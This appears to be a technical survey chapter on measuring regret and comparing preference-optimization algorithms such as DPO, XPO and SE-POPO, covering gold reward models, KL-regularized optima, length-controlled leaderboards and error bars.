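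The right scorer depends on the claim. To test whether an algorithm reduces regret under the oracle that labelled its data, the experimenter should score with that oracle, since an independent scorer adds an error unrelated to the algorithm. To claim that people would prefer the resulting model, the experimenter needs people or an independent scorer. Reporting several scores over the course of training helps locate a failure:

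| Score that keeps rising | Score that falls | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Training oracle | The policy exploits the proxy's errors |
| Training oracle | Independent scorer | The policy exploits the oracle's errors, or the second scorer misjudges unfamiliar responses |
| Both reward models | Human win rate | The two reward models share an error |

For DPO, the reward differences implied by the policy's probabilities take the place of the proxy's scores in the first row.

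Chen and colleagues' argument is strongest when people provide the labels throughout. People who dislike overlong answers would then correct a policy that had learned to write them for a reward model. An experiment with a reward model as its oracle lacks that correction, so it cannot show how well the algorithm would learn from people. An algorithm might lead in the experiment because it finds the oracle's errors faster, and that advantage would disappear with human labels.

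### How far gold scores carry over to people

Gao and colleagues measure the loss from the proxy's mistakes in approximating the gold model. They note that their set-up cannot capture a second loss, which arises when labels differ from what people actually want. They leave validation of the synthetic setting to future work and suggest that correlated errors among reward models might keep its results from transferring.

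Human preferences also vary more than a model's scores. Dai and colleagues tested part of this difference by adding 15 percent label noise to the proxy's training data. The noise lowered every algorithm's gold score, but BSPO, their own method, still scored highest. BSPO gives the lowest possible value to any token that is implausible under the proxy's training data. Random noise only roughly imitates human disagreement, which often follows consistent differences in taste.

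Dai and colleagues also ran a check without a gold model. They trained a proxy on an existing preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and used it to train policies with three algorithms. These were BSPO; PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the proxy score; and WCO, which takes the lowest score from several proxies. GPT-4o then compared responses from saved policies in place of human raters, although the paper calls this human evaluation.

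| Algorithm | Win rate against the initial policy, 79 steps | Win rate, 158 steps | Elo rating, 79 steps | Elo rating, 158 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% | 1182 | 1164 |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% | 1225 | 1254 |

The proxy score rose throughout for all three algorithms, but only BSPO kept improving in GPT-4o's comparisons. PPO ended below the initial policy's Elo rating of 1178. These results resemble those of the synthetic experiments, where BSPO reached the highest gold score and PPO overoptimized.

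The effect is modest. Elo ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with 400 points equal to about 2.3 units of reward. PPO's fall between the two checkpoints, which Dai and colleagues call severe, is therefore about 0.10 units, and BSPO's final lead over the initial policy is about 0.43. The tables of win rates and ratings give no confidence intervals, and GPT-4o's biases could also affect the ranking. No gold model scored these policies, so the check supports the general pattern but doesn't show that gold scores predict human ratings.

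A gold model's accuracy on human comparisons is only limited evidence that it scores policies correctly. Wen and colleagues measured how well a reward model's agreement with the gold model predicted the regret of policies optimized against that reward model. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and reward models with similar accuracy led to policies with quite different regret. For reinforcement learning, the most predictive tests compared high-ranked responses with middling ones. The gold model is itself a proxy for people, so the same caution applies to its accuracy on human comparisons. A check of the gold model should therefore use good responses, since those are what a trained policy produces.

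An experimenter can test the gold model directly by having people compare the initial policy's responses with those of policies saved before, near and after the gold peak. If gold scores are on the log-odds scale, a score difference of Δ predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response with probability σ(Δ). Suppose the gold model predicts an 80 percent win rate for the trained policy on a group of pairs with similar score differences, but people prefer the trained policy's response in only 60 percent of them. The gold score difference is then about 1.4, while people's choices imply a difference of about 0.4.

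Running the same comparison on pairs from the initial policy helps explain the discrepancy. If the predictions are equally inflated there, the gold model's scale is wrong, and rescaling its scores corrects the size of the gaps without changing the order of the policies. If the predictions are accurate there but inflated for the trained policy's pairs, training has probably moved the policy towards responses that the gold model overrates. Rescaling cannot correct that, and the order of the policies may also be wrong.

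## Estimating the best attainable score

To turn a policy's gold score into a regret, an experimenter needs a stand-in for the unknown best policy. The choice of stand-in doesn't affect which of two policies ranks higher, because both are compared with the same one, but it does affect how much regret each appears to have.

Most stand-ins for the best attainable score make regret look too small. The score of any response already found or policy already trained is attainable, so the best attainable score is at least that high. Experiments overestimate regret when the comparator is exempt from a restriction on the policy, such as the KL penalty, or when scoring errors inflate the comparator's score.

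### Four comparators

| Comparator | Measured regret | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in a fixed pool of responses | Exact for a policy that chooses from the pool, too low for one that writes freely | Better responses may exist outside the pool |
| Best-of-N under the gold model | Too low | N draws can miss the best response |
| Policy trained at length on the gold model | Too low | Training may stop short of the optimum |
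| Best option in a small bandit with known parameters | Exact | The experimenter can list every option |

To use a fixed pool, an experimenter collects perhaps 100 responses per prompt, scores them and takes the highest score as the best attainable. A policy that can generate responses outside the pool can exceed that score, which makes its measured regret negative. The experimenter therefore restricts the policy to the pool by rescaling its probabilities for those responses to sum to one. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) defines simple regret over a finite set in this way.

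For best-of-N, the responses usually come from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues used one large set of responses to estimate the expected result for every smaller N. If the score is still rising at the largest N, the comparator is clearly too low. Training can also exceed the best-of-N score. When Gao and colleagues optimized the same proxy with both methods, reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

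A policy trained directly on the gold model learns from numerical scores, which are more informative than preference labels, and it can reach responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Using its score as the best attainable score understates the regret of other policies by exactly its own regret. If it explores as poorly as the algorithms under test, it will probably miss the same high-scoring responses. This comparator suits experiments like that of Wen and colleagues, who measured the regret of policies optimized against faulty reward models, because the gap between its score and theirs shows how much the faults lowered their scores.

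Researchers can calculate regret exactly for a small bandit problem, but the result applies only to that problem, and Verma, Lin and colleagues leave language models to future work. When the options form a continuous range, as in the synthetic problems of Mehta and colleagues, the optimum is an approximation, and a search that misses the highest peak underestimates regret.

Noisy scores have the opposite effect. Suppose ten responses are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score is about 0.77 too high on average, and so is the measured regret. Rescoring the winner with new ratings removes this error. A deterministic gold model doesn't introduce this error.

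### The optimum under a KL penalty

KL-regularized regret has an optimum with an exact formula. For a single prompt, define

Z(x) = E[exp(r(x, y)/β)], with y from the reference policy

The Gibbs policy is π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the KL-regularized objective cancels the reference policy, which leaves

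J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π_β)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best attainable value for the prompt and the regret are therefore

V⋆(x) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)], with y from the reference policy

KL-regularized regret = V⋆(x) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π, π_β)

Averaging over prompts gives the regret of the whole policy.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, point out that the formula for V⋆ averages over the reference policy alone, so sampling that policy is enough to estimate it. With N sampled responses, the estimate is

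V̂(x) = β log((1/N) · Σ exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β))

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but noise in that average makes its logarithm too low in expectation. Brantley and colleagues show that this bias shrinks quickly as N grows if the reference policy's chance of a correct answer stays above some positive minimum.

The comparator must match the kind of regret. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) defines a separate shortfall for cases where the Gibbs policy is the comparator but only the unpenalized score matters. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) splits such a shortfall into the regularized gap and a difference between KL terms. In the notation used here,

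Reward gap to π_β = KL-regularized regret + β · [KL(π_β, π_ref) − KL(π, π_ref)]

This gap can be negative, because a policy that moves further from the reference than the Gibbs policy can earn more reward. Using a best-of-N reward as the comparator for J_β is the opposite mistake, unless the experimenter subtracts the divergence penalty from that reward. For N = 60,000 the divergence is about 10, so at β = 0.2 the penalty is about 2 units of reward.

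### A rare good response

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 3, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The optimal values for two strengths of penalty are

β = 1: log(0.70 + 0.29·e + 0.01·e³) = 0.52

β = 0.2: 0.2 · log(0.70 + 0.29·e⁵ + 0.01·e¹⁵) = 2.08

At β = 0.2, the rare response accounts for 99.9 percent of the sum inside the logarithm, although the reference policy produces it only 1 percent of the time. The probability that 50 samples from the reference policy all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. The table shows the estimates when the 50 samples contain the rare response once and when they don't contain it at all, with the other two responses in their usual proportions.

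| β | True optimum | Estimate without the rare response | Estimate with it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 0.76 | 2.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.95 | 0.99 | 2.96 |

Under a weak penalty, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the sample contains the rare response. Weak penalties are common in practice. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best values of β reported for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

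At β = 0.2, the estimate averages about 1.3 over many sets of 50 samples, which is 0.7 too low. The error is not visible from a single set that lacks the rare response. Resampling from such a set gives an estimate of 0.76 with a standard error of only about 0.04, and its best-of-N curve levels off at 1. It takes 299 samples to have a 95 percent chance of drawing the rare response at least once, and about 3 million if the response has a probability of one in a million.

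### Why exploration methods need another comparator

Exploration methods exist to find rare good responses, so the error matters most for them. Three policies for the same prompt, at β = 0.2, show the effect:

| Policy | Value J_β | True regret | Regret measured against 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reference policy | 0.32 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| B: the best policy that never gives the rare response | 0.76 | 1.32 | 0.00 |
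| C: the Gibbs policy | 2.08 | 0.00 | −1.32 |

Policy B appears to be optimal, and policy C, which does give the rare response, has negative regret. The difference between their regrets is still correct, but an experimenter who rounds negative regrets up to zero would report a tie. Claims about the share of regret that exploration removes would also be wrong, because B's measured regret is zero.

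The estimate is reliable when the reference policy has good coverage, which *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) describes as the ability to generate diverse responses for a wide range of prompts. In those cases, however, ordinary sampling already finds the good responses, so exploration has less to add.

Li and Yan study a bandit with a similar structure whose optimum is known. A poor response has reward 0 and reference probability 1 − 2/κ. Two good responses have rewards R and R − 2 and probability 1/κ each. They analyse a scheme that compares the current policy's response with one from the reference policy, as they say XPO in effect does. The reference policy nearly always supplies the poor response, so the labels show that both good responses beat it but not which one is better. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, regret then stays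 at or above 0.01 up to round κ or e^R/2, whichever comes first.

With κ = 100, R = 5 and β = 1, a policy that treats the two good responses as equal has a value of 0.62. The optimum is 0.98, so the policy's true regret is 0.36. Fifty reference samples contain neither good response 36 percent of the time. In those cases, the estimated optimum is 0 and the policy's measured regret is −0.62.

Responses found by the algorithms under test can improve the comparator. Because every term in Z is positive, any known response y gives a lower limit on the optimum:

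V⋆(x) ≥ r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x)

For the rare response at β = 0.2, the limit is 3 − 0.92 = 2.08, almost exactly the optimum. The limit is less useful for long texts, because any exact wording has a tiny probability. If the reference policy gives a wording a log-probability of −200, the limit at β = 0.2 is 40 units below the wording's reward.

### Limits from both sides

An experimenter can also estimate Z from responses that another policy q wrote, by giving each one the weight

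w = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / q(y|x)

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z if q can produce every response the reference policy can. With a single response, the expected value of β log w is J_β(q), the value of q. Averaging more weights before taking the logarithm brings the estimate closer to V⋆, though it is still too low on average.

In the example, if each of 50 samples is equally likely to come from policy C or the reference policy, the estimate of V⋆ has a typical error of about 0.03. Mixing in samples from the exploring policy therefore corrects for a response that the reference policy rarely produces, but not for one that neither policy produces. For long responses, each weight is the product of the probability ratios of hundreds of tokens, so the weights can vary enormously and a few samples may dominate the average.

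Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, reduce this problem by building many responses at once, token by token. A learned function predicts how well each partial response will turn out, and the method copies promising ones and drops others. This gives a lower limit on log Z. They also derive an upper limit, which requires one of the responses to be an exact sample from the optimal policy. In the example, with 50 responses from the reference policy and no copying step, the two limits average about 1.3 and 2.3, and the true value is 2.08.

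Rejection sampling can provide the exact sample if the experimenter knows a ceiling r_max on the reward. It draws a response from the reference policy and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). With r_max = 3 and β = 0.2, about one draw in 100 is kept, so estimating the upper limit takes about as many draws as finding the rare response. Setting r_max to the highest reward seen so far is unsafe. If that reward is 1, the kept sample will almost certainly not be the rare response, and the upper limit can fall below the true optimum.

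### Regret of trained language models

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues use their limits to estimate how far language models' responses are from a target distribution. When the target is the Gibbs policy, the KL divergence from the policy to the target, multiplied by β, is the KL-regularized regret. The comparator is then the exact optimum, whose value lies between the two limits. They also estimate the divergence in the other direction, which becomes large when a policy almost never gives responses that the optimum favours.

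Brantley and colleagues estimate V⋆ for every training prompt, but they use the estimates to train their algorithm, A*-PO, and report accuracy instead of regret. The estimates would make poor comparators because each uses only eight samples and β = 1/2, while training uses β = 0.001. On a problem that the starting model solves 5 percent of the time, V⋆ is 0.14 at β = 1/2 and 0.997 at β = 0.001. All eight samples fail on that problem 66 percent of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. An optional step drops problems where every sample fails from training, and regret averaged over the rest would leave out many of the problems where exploration could help most.

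*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) applies the same formula to samples from an older copy of the current policy instead of from the reference policy. This gives the best value under a penalty for diverging from that copy. The optimum changes whenever training replaces the copy, so regrets from different stages are measured against different optima.

Brantley and colleagues' accuracy results can be used to compare stand-ins for reward regret. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on problems from four mathematics competitions, where a response earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Averaged over 32 attempts, the A*-PO policy solved 21.57 percent of problems. They also report how many problems each model solved at least once in 32 attempts, which is best-of-32 under the true reward.

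| Comparator | Score | Measured regret of the A*-PO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, starting model | 42.50 | 20.9 |
| Best-of-32, A*-PO policy | 50.83 | 29.3 |
| Best-of-32, PPO policy | 55.00 | 33.4 |
| A correct answer to every problem | 100.00 | 78.4 |

Every problem has a correct answer, so the last row gives the exact reward regret against the best possible responses. Regret measured against the comparator from the starting model is about a quarter of that value, and regret measured against the one from the PPO policy is less than half. The last row may overstate regret against the best policy a model of this size could represent, because such a model may be unable to solve every problem. An experimenter who uses a gold reward model instead of an answer key has only comparators like those in the first three rows.

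## Reading leaderboard results

Leaderboards don't require finding a best attainable score because they only rank models against one another. Papers on online preference optimization often report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, whose designers wanted a cheap way to predict which models people prefer. That is different from measuring regret under the preferences used to label an algorithm's training data.

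### Prompts, opponents and judges

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions | 80 questions with a follow-up | 500 hard prompts |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | None | An early GPT-4 |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | Probability that the response is better | Grade out of 10 | Preference on a five-point scale |
| Score | Average probability, corrected for length | Average grade | Estimated win rate |

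**AlpacaEval 2.0** uses instructions that resemble those users typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the judge compares each pair of responses once, with the two in random order. The raw score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced **MT-Bench**, which has ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of all 160 grades, so a single answer that drops from 10 to 1 lowers it by about 0.06.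 The score doesn't compare the model with an opponent, so it is not a win rate and doesn't estimate preference regret. Differences in score would match differences in reward regret only if GPT-4's grades rose in proportion to the true reward.

**Arena-Hard** draws on 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. They discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities, dropped weak topics, and took two prompts from each of 250 topics. The judge writes its own answer before comparing two responses, and it compares each pair in both orders. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a win rate, which is not a plain share of wins because heavy losses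 count for more than narrow ones.

In 2024, Li and colleagues classed AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as static and Arena-Hard as frequently updated, so Arena-Hard scores are comparable only if they come from the same version. The opponents in the table date from 2023. A current frontier model would beat them so often that its score would not be very informative, but they are still a fair match for the small models used in most experiments. Some newer papers don't use these leaderboards. Asghari and colleagues evaluate on held-out prompts instead, and Brantley and colleagues on mathematics problems.

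### Length control in AlpacaEval

Developers can exploit a judge's preference for long answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its raw AlpacaEval score was 22.9, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3. Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

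P(judge prefers y) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + prompt term)

The model term is the tested model's overall advantage over the opponent. Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The prompt term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the opponent.

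The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every prompt once, from all models on the leaderboard.
2. Fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so that a new entry doesn't change the old scores.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts.

Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to −0.6 on one prompt, φ is 1, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 0.76. The regression predicts a win probability of σ(0.16), or 54 percent. The corrected probability leaves out the length term and is σ(−0.6), or 35 percent.

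The correction works well but not completely. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score was still 41.9 under one of the two instructions and 51.6 under the other. Asking for detail raised Claude 2.1's corrected score by 5 points and GPT-3.5's by 2.7, compared with their normal answers. Some of this may be real improvement, since a request for detail can also change the content.

Other biases remain, such as a preference for lists or for the judge's own writing, unless someone adds them to the regression. A constant length advantage is also hard to remove. The regression learns the effect of length from its variation across prompts, so if a policy's responses are longer than the opponent's by about the same amount every time, it can't easily separate the effect of length from the model term. Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of φ, the length coefficient, which pushes more of such an advantage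 into the model term. They added the penalty because developers could otherwise truncate bad answers so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Truncation raised the score of one set of GPT-4 outputs from 3.7 to 25.9 without the penalty, and still to 12.2 with it.

Length control also changes the quantity being estimated. People sometimes prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they asked for, and the correction removes that advantage too. The corrected score estimates how the policy would do if its responses had a different length. With a perfect judge, a difference between two raw scores would be a difference in preference regret, but a difference between two corrected scores would not be exactly the same quantity.

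*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports results before and after the correction for SELM, an algorithm that adds an exploration term to DPO. With Llama 3 as the base model, SELM leads DPO by 2.6 points before the correction and 1.5 after it. With Zephyr, another open model, the correction increases the lead from 1.2 points to 2.1.

### What changes between a regret bound and a leaderboard

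A theorem about preference regret assumes one prompt distribution, one source of preferences and one opponent. A leaderboard changes all three, so if an algorithm with a proved regret bound scores badly, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the cause is the new prompts, the new judge, the new opponent or the algorithm itself.

The objective can also differ between the proof and the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues prove that SELM's cumulative regret grows no faster than √T, but that regret includes a KL penalty, which leaderboard scores leave out. They trained on labels from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model, but report GPT-4 models' scores for the policy after each round. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) also presents √T bounds on cumulative regret alongside results on five benchmark datasets.

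Chen and colleagues changed the prompts first and then the judge, which makes their results easier to interpret. They tested on held-out prompts from the training distribution, then on AlpacaEval's prompts with the training oracle still as judge, and finally on AlpacaEval 2.0 itself. Changing the prompts alone is enough to reverse a ranking. The table compares their DPO policy after one round with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the model.

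| Model | Win rate, held-out prompts | Average reward, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | Average reward, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, round 1 | 62.40 | −4.50 | 78.13 | −6.02 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.35 | −6.77 | 87.02 | −3.42 |

The DPO policy scores higher than Meta's model on prompts like those in its own training data, but lower on AlpacaEval's prompts. The judge is the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the reversal. The choice of opponent doesn't explain it either, because the average rewards also reverse and they don't depend on an opponent. The prompts must therefore be the cause.

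The second step changes the judge and the opponent together and adds length control. SE-POPO's lead over DPO in the third round is 1.0 point on held-out prompts, 1.1 on AlpacaEval's prompts with the training oracle, and 4.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0. A small improvement raises a win rate near 40 percent by more points than one above 90 percent, so the leads are easier to compare in log-odds, where they are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.17. This conversion is rough because it uses overall win rates, but it suggests that the change of prompts enlarged the lead more than the change of judge and opponent did.

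An experimenter who has saved the responses can separate the causes further by swapping the judges. They can use the training oracle to compare the policy's answers with those of AlpacaEval's opponent, and use AlpacaEval's judge to compare responses to the held-out prompts. If the order of two policies changes only when the judge changes, the reversal comes from the difference between the judges and is not evidence against the regret bound.

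### Three algorithms on two leaderboards

The leaderboard results that Chen and colleagues report also include response lengths, which AlpacaEval counts in characters.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-SFT, the starting model | 10.20 | 7.69 | 1,182 |
| DPO | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 |
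| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 8.16 | 1,899 |
| Llama-3-405B-Instruct | 39.30 | – | 1,988 |

XPO is 2.1 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 but 0.07 behind on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench gap is a total of 11 grade points across 160 answers, so two poor answers could produce it. It is too small to show that GPT-4 generally prefers DPO's responses.

The starting model writes much less than AlpacaEval's opponent, whose answers average 2,049 characters, and the trained policies write more. Any length bias that remains after the correction will therefore inflate their gains over the starting model. It could also explain part of XPO's lead over DPO, because XPO's responses are 89 characters longer. It is less likely to explain SE-POPO's lead over XPO, because their average lengths differ by only 12 characters.

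SE-POPO's score is also slightly above that of Llama-3-405B-Instruct, a model about 50 times as large, but this doesn't mean the two are equally capable. Three rounds of DPO more than tripled the starting model's AlpacaEval score but raised its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 62.6 to 63.1 percent. Training taught the model to write answers that the judge prefers on fairly simple instructions, where a larger model's extra knowledge may matter little.

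The 8-billion-parameter SELM policy scores higher than Llama-3-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, by 34.67 to 33.17. But it scores lower, by 8.25 to 9.01, on MT-Bench, which includes mathematics, coding and reasoning.

### Tests for lost abilities

Many papers also report results on tests with fixed answers, such as MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. These tests can detect what researchers call the alignment tax, in which training on preferences damages skills that the preference labels rarely reward. When SELM trained a Zephyr model for three rounds, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 15.4 to 24.3, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.2 to 43.8 percent.

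Benchmarks such as MMLU don't measure preference regret, because a correct answer earns the same credit however much people like the response. Zheng and colleagues show how far MMLU scores can diverge from those on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades. They trained one version of the chatbot Vicuna-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a much larger set. The versions scored 5.95 and 6.00 on MT-Bench but 37.3 and 47.1 percent on MMLU. A small set of good conversations was enough to teach the style that GPT-4 rewards, but it added little knowledge.

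The useful comparison is therefore whether any algorithm lost more than the others. Chen and colleagues tested their policies on nine such benchmarks. After three rounds, all three algorithms had lost 1 to 2 points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and up to 1.3 points on GPQA, which is harder. The largest gap between the algorithms on any test was 1.3 points, so none had clearly lost more than the others.

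Chen and colleagues also count how many tests each algorithm wins. They report four for SE-POPO, three for DPO and two for XPO, but in the third-round scores in their table, XPO wins three and DPO wins two. The count means little either way, because a win can be as small as SE-POPO's 0.02 points on MMLU.

### Agreement with human votes

Researchers usually judge a leaderboard's validity by how well its ranking correlates with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.07). Li and colleagues compared all three benchmarks on 20 models and also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap.

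| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with English votes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with votes on hard prompts, adjusted for style | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Separability | 87% | 83% | 23% |

AlpacaEval's correlation is 0.98, 0.92 or 0.88, depending on which models and votes are used. Each team also found its own benchmark best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

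A high correlation across many models is weak evidence that a benchmark ranks two similar models correctly. The 20 models ranged from Llama 2 and Vicuna to GPT-4 Turbo, and the top of such a list is easy to distinguish from the bottom. A benchmark that swapped first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the list would order ten neighbouring pairs wrongly and still have a rank correlation of 0.985. MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.90 but could confidently separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs.

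Policies that start from one base model and differ only in the training algorithm are closer than most pairs on that list. Li and colleagues point out that separability matters most for such cases, such as checkpoints from one training run, but they tested only separate models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly all comparisons between very unequal models, but on only about 70 percent between closely matched ones. If GPT-4's errors are random, 70 percent agreement makes the measured gap in win rate 60 percent smaller than the true gap.

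The two benchmarks in the SELM experiments often rank close variants differently. Zhang and colleagues report scores after each of three rounds for two algorithms and two base models, which gives eight round-to-round changes. Both scores rose in four, they moved in opposite directions in three, and in one MT-Bench stayed the same. Nobody collected human votes on these policies, so the data can't show which ranking was right.

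Style alone can also change the ranking of closely related models. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different instructions about how to write and scored each version on Arena-Hard, with and without a correction for length and formatting.

| Instruction | Score | Score with style correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
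| No formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking the model for detail raises its score by 9 points without the correction and lowers it by 2 with it. The underlying model is the same in both cases, and the 9-point gain is more than twice SE-POPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0. In more extreme tests, outputs with no useful content have scored highly on automatic benchmarks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, let a few companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result, which inflates the published score. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended testing before release.

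Similar selection can happen within a single paper. Chen and colleagues tried five exploration weights for XPO and SE-POPO in the first round and chose among them by AlpacaEval performance. DPO has no such weight, so there was no comparable search for it. If all five settings were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be about 1.2 points too high on average. The third-round scores are probably inflated by less, because those policies went through two more rounds of training, but they were evaluated on the same prompts.

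## Deciding whether the difference between two algorithms is real

Policies trained from one base model often differ by only a point or two on a benchmark, and repeating the experiment could change their scores by as much. An experimenter needs enough prompts to show that one trained model beats another, and also needs several training runs of each algorithm to show that one algorithm is better.

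### Four sources of variation

| Source | What changes in a repetition | What reduces the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation prompts | The test uses other prompts from the same distribution | More prompts |
| Sampled responses | The policy answers the same prompt differently | Several responses per prompt |
| Judge | The judge gives another verdict on the same pair | Repeated verdicts |
| Training run | The same algorithm produces a different policy | More training runs |

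Repeated verdicts average out only the random part of a judge's error, since a judge that favours long answers favours them every time.

Suppose an experimenter trains each of two algorithms S times and tests all the policies on the same n prompts. The variance of the measured lead, which is the square of its standard error, is

V_run / S + V_prompt / n + V_rest / (S · n)

V_run is the variance of the lead between training runs, and V_prompt is its variance between prompts. V_rest covers the sampled responses, the judge's randomness and any tendency of particular runs to do well on particular prompts. More prompts don't reduce the first term, and more runs don't reduce the second. If the three standard deviations are 1, 20 and 45 points, the standard errors are as follows:

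| Runs per algorithm | Prompts | Standard error of the lead | Standard error if V_run is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 8,050 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 805 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8,050 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

An experimenter with one run per algorithm cannot estimate V_run and can report only the figure in the last column. With 8,050 prompts, that figure is about half the true standard error.

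### Why one training run is not enough

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, so that researchers could test claims about the procedure. In online preference optimization, chance affects every round, because the responses a policy happens to sample determine which pairs the oracle labels, and those labels shape the next policy.

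A repetition therefore has to include every round. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats its multi-stage training this way, using three seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Each later stage continues from the checkpoint with the same seed.

Results can vary more between runs than papers usually report. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed produced a spread about twice as large as the usual error bar. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO five times and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K.

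Repeating the evaluation doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) trained and evaluated each of its main models once. On one dataset, it then tested the judge's stability by repeating the GPT-based evaluation three times, and separately tested the method's stability with three new training runs.

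Repeated training on fixed prompts also doesn't measure how much the result depends on which prompts were chosen. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If their answers never change, repeating the test always gives the same gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

### The standard error of a win rate

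Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population. If each prompt gives a plain win or loss, a win rate W on n prompts has a standard error of

SE = √(W(1 − W) / n)

A win rate of 40 percent on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.7 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of √(1.7² + 1.7²) = 2.4 points, so a lead has to exceed about 4.8 points to be significant at the 5 percent level.

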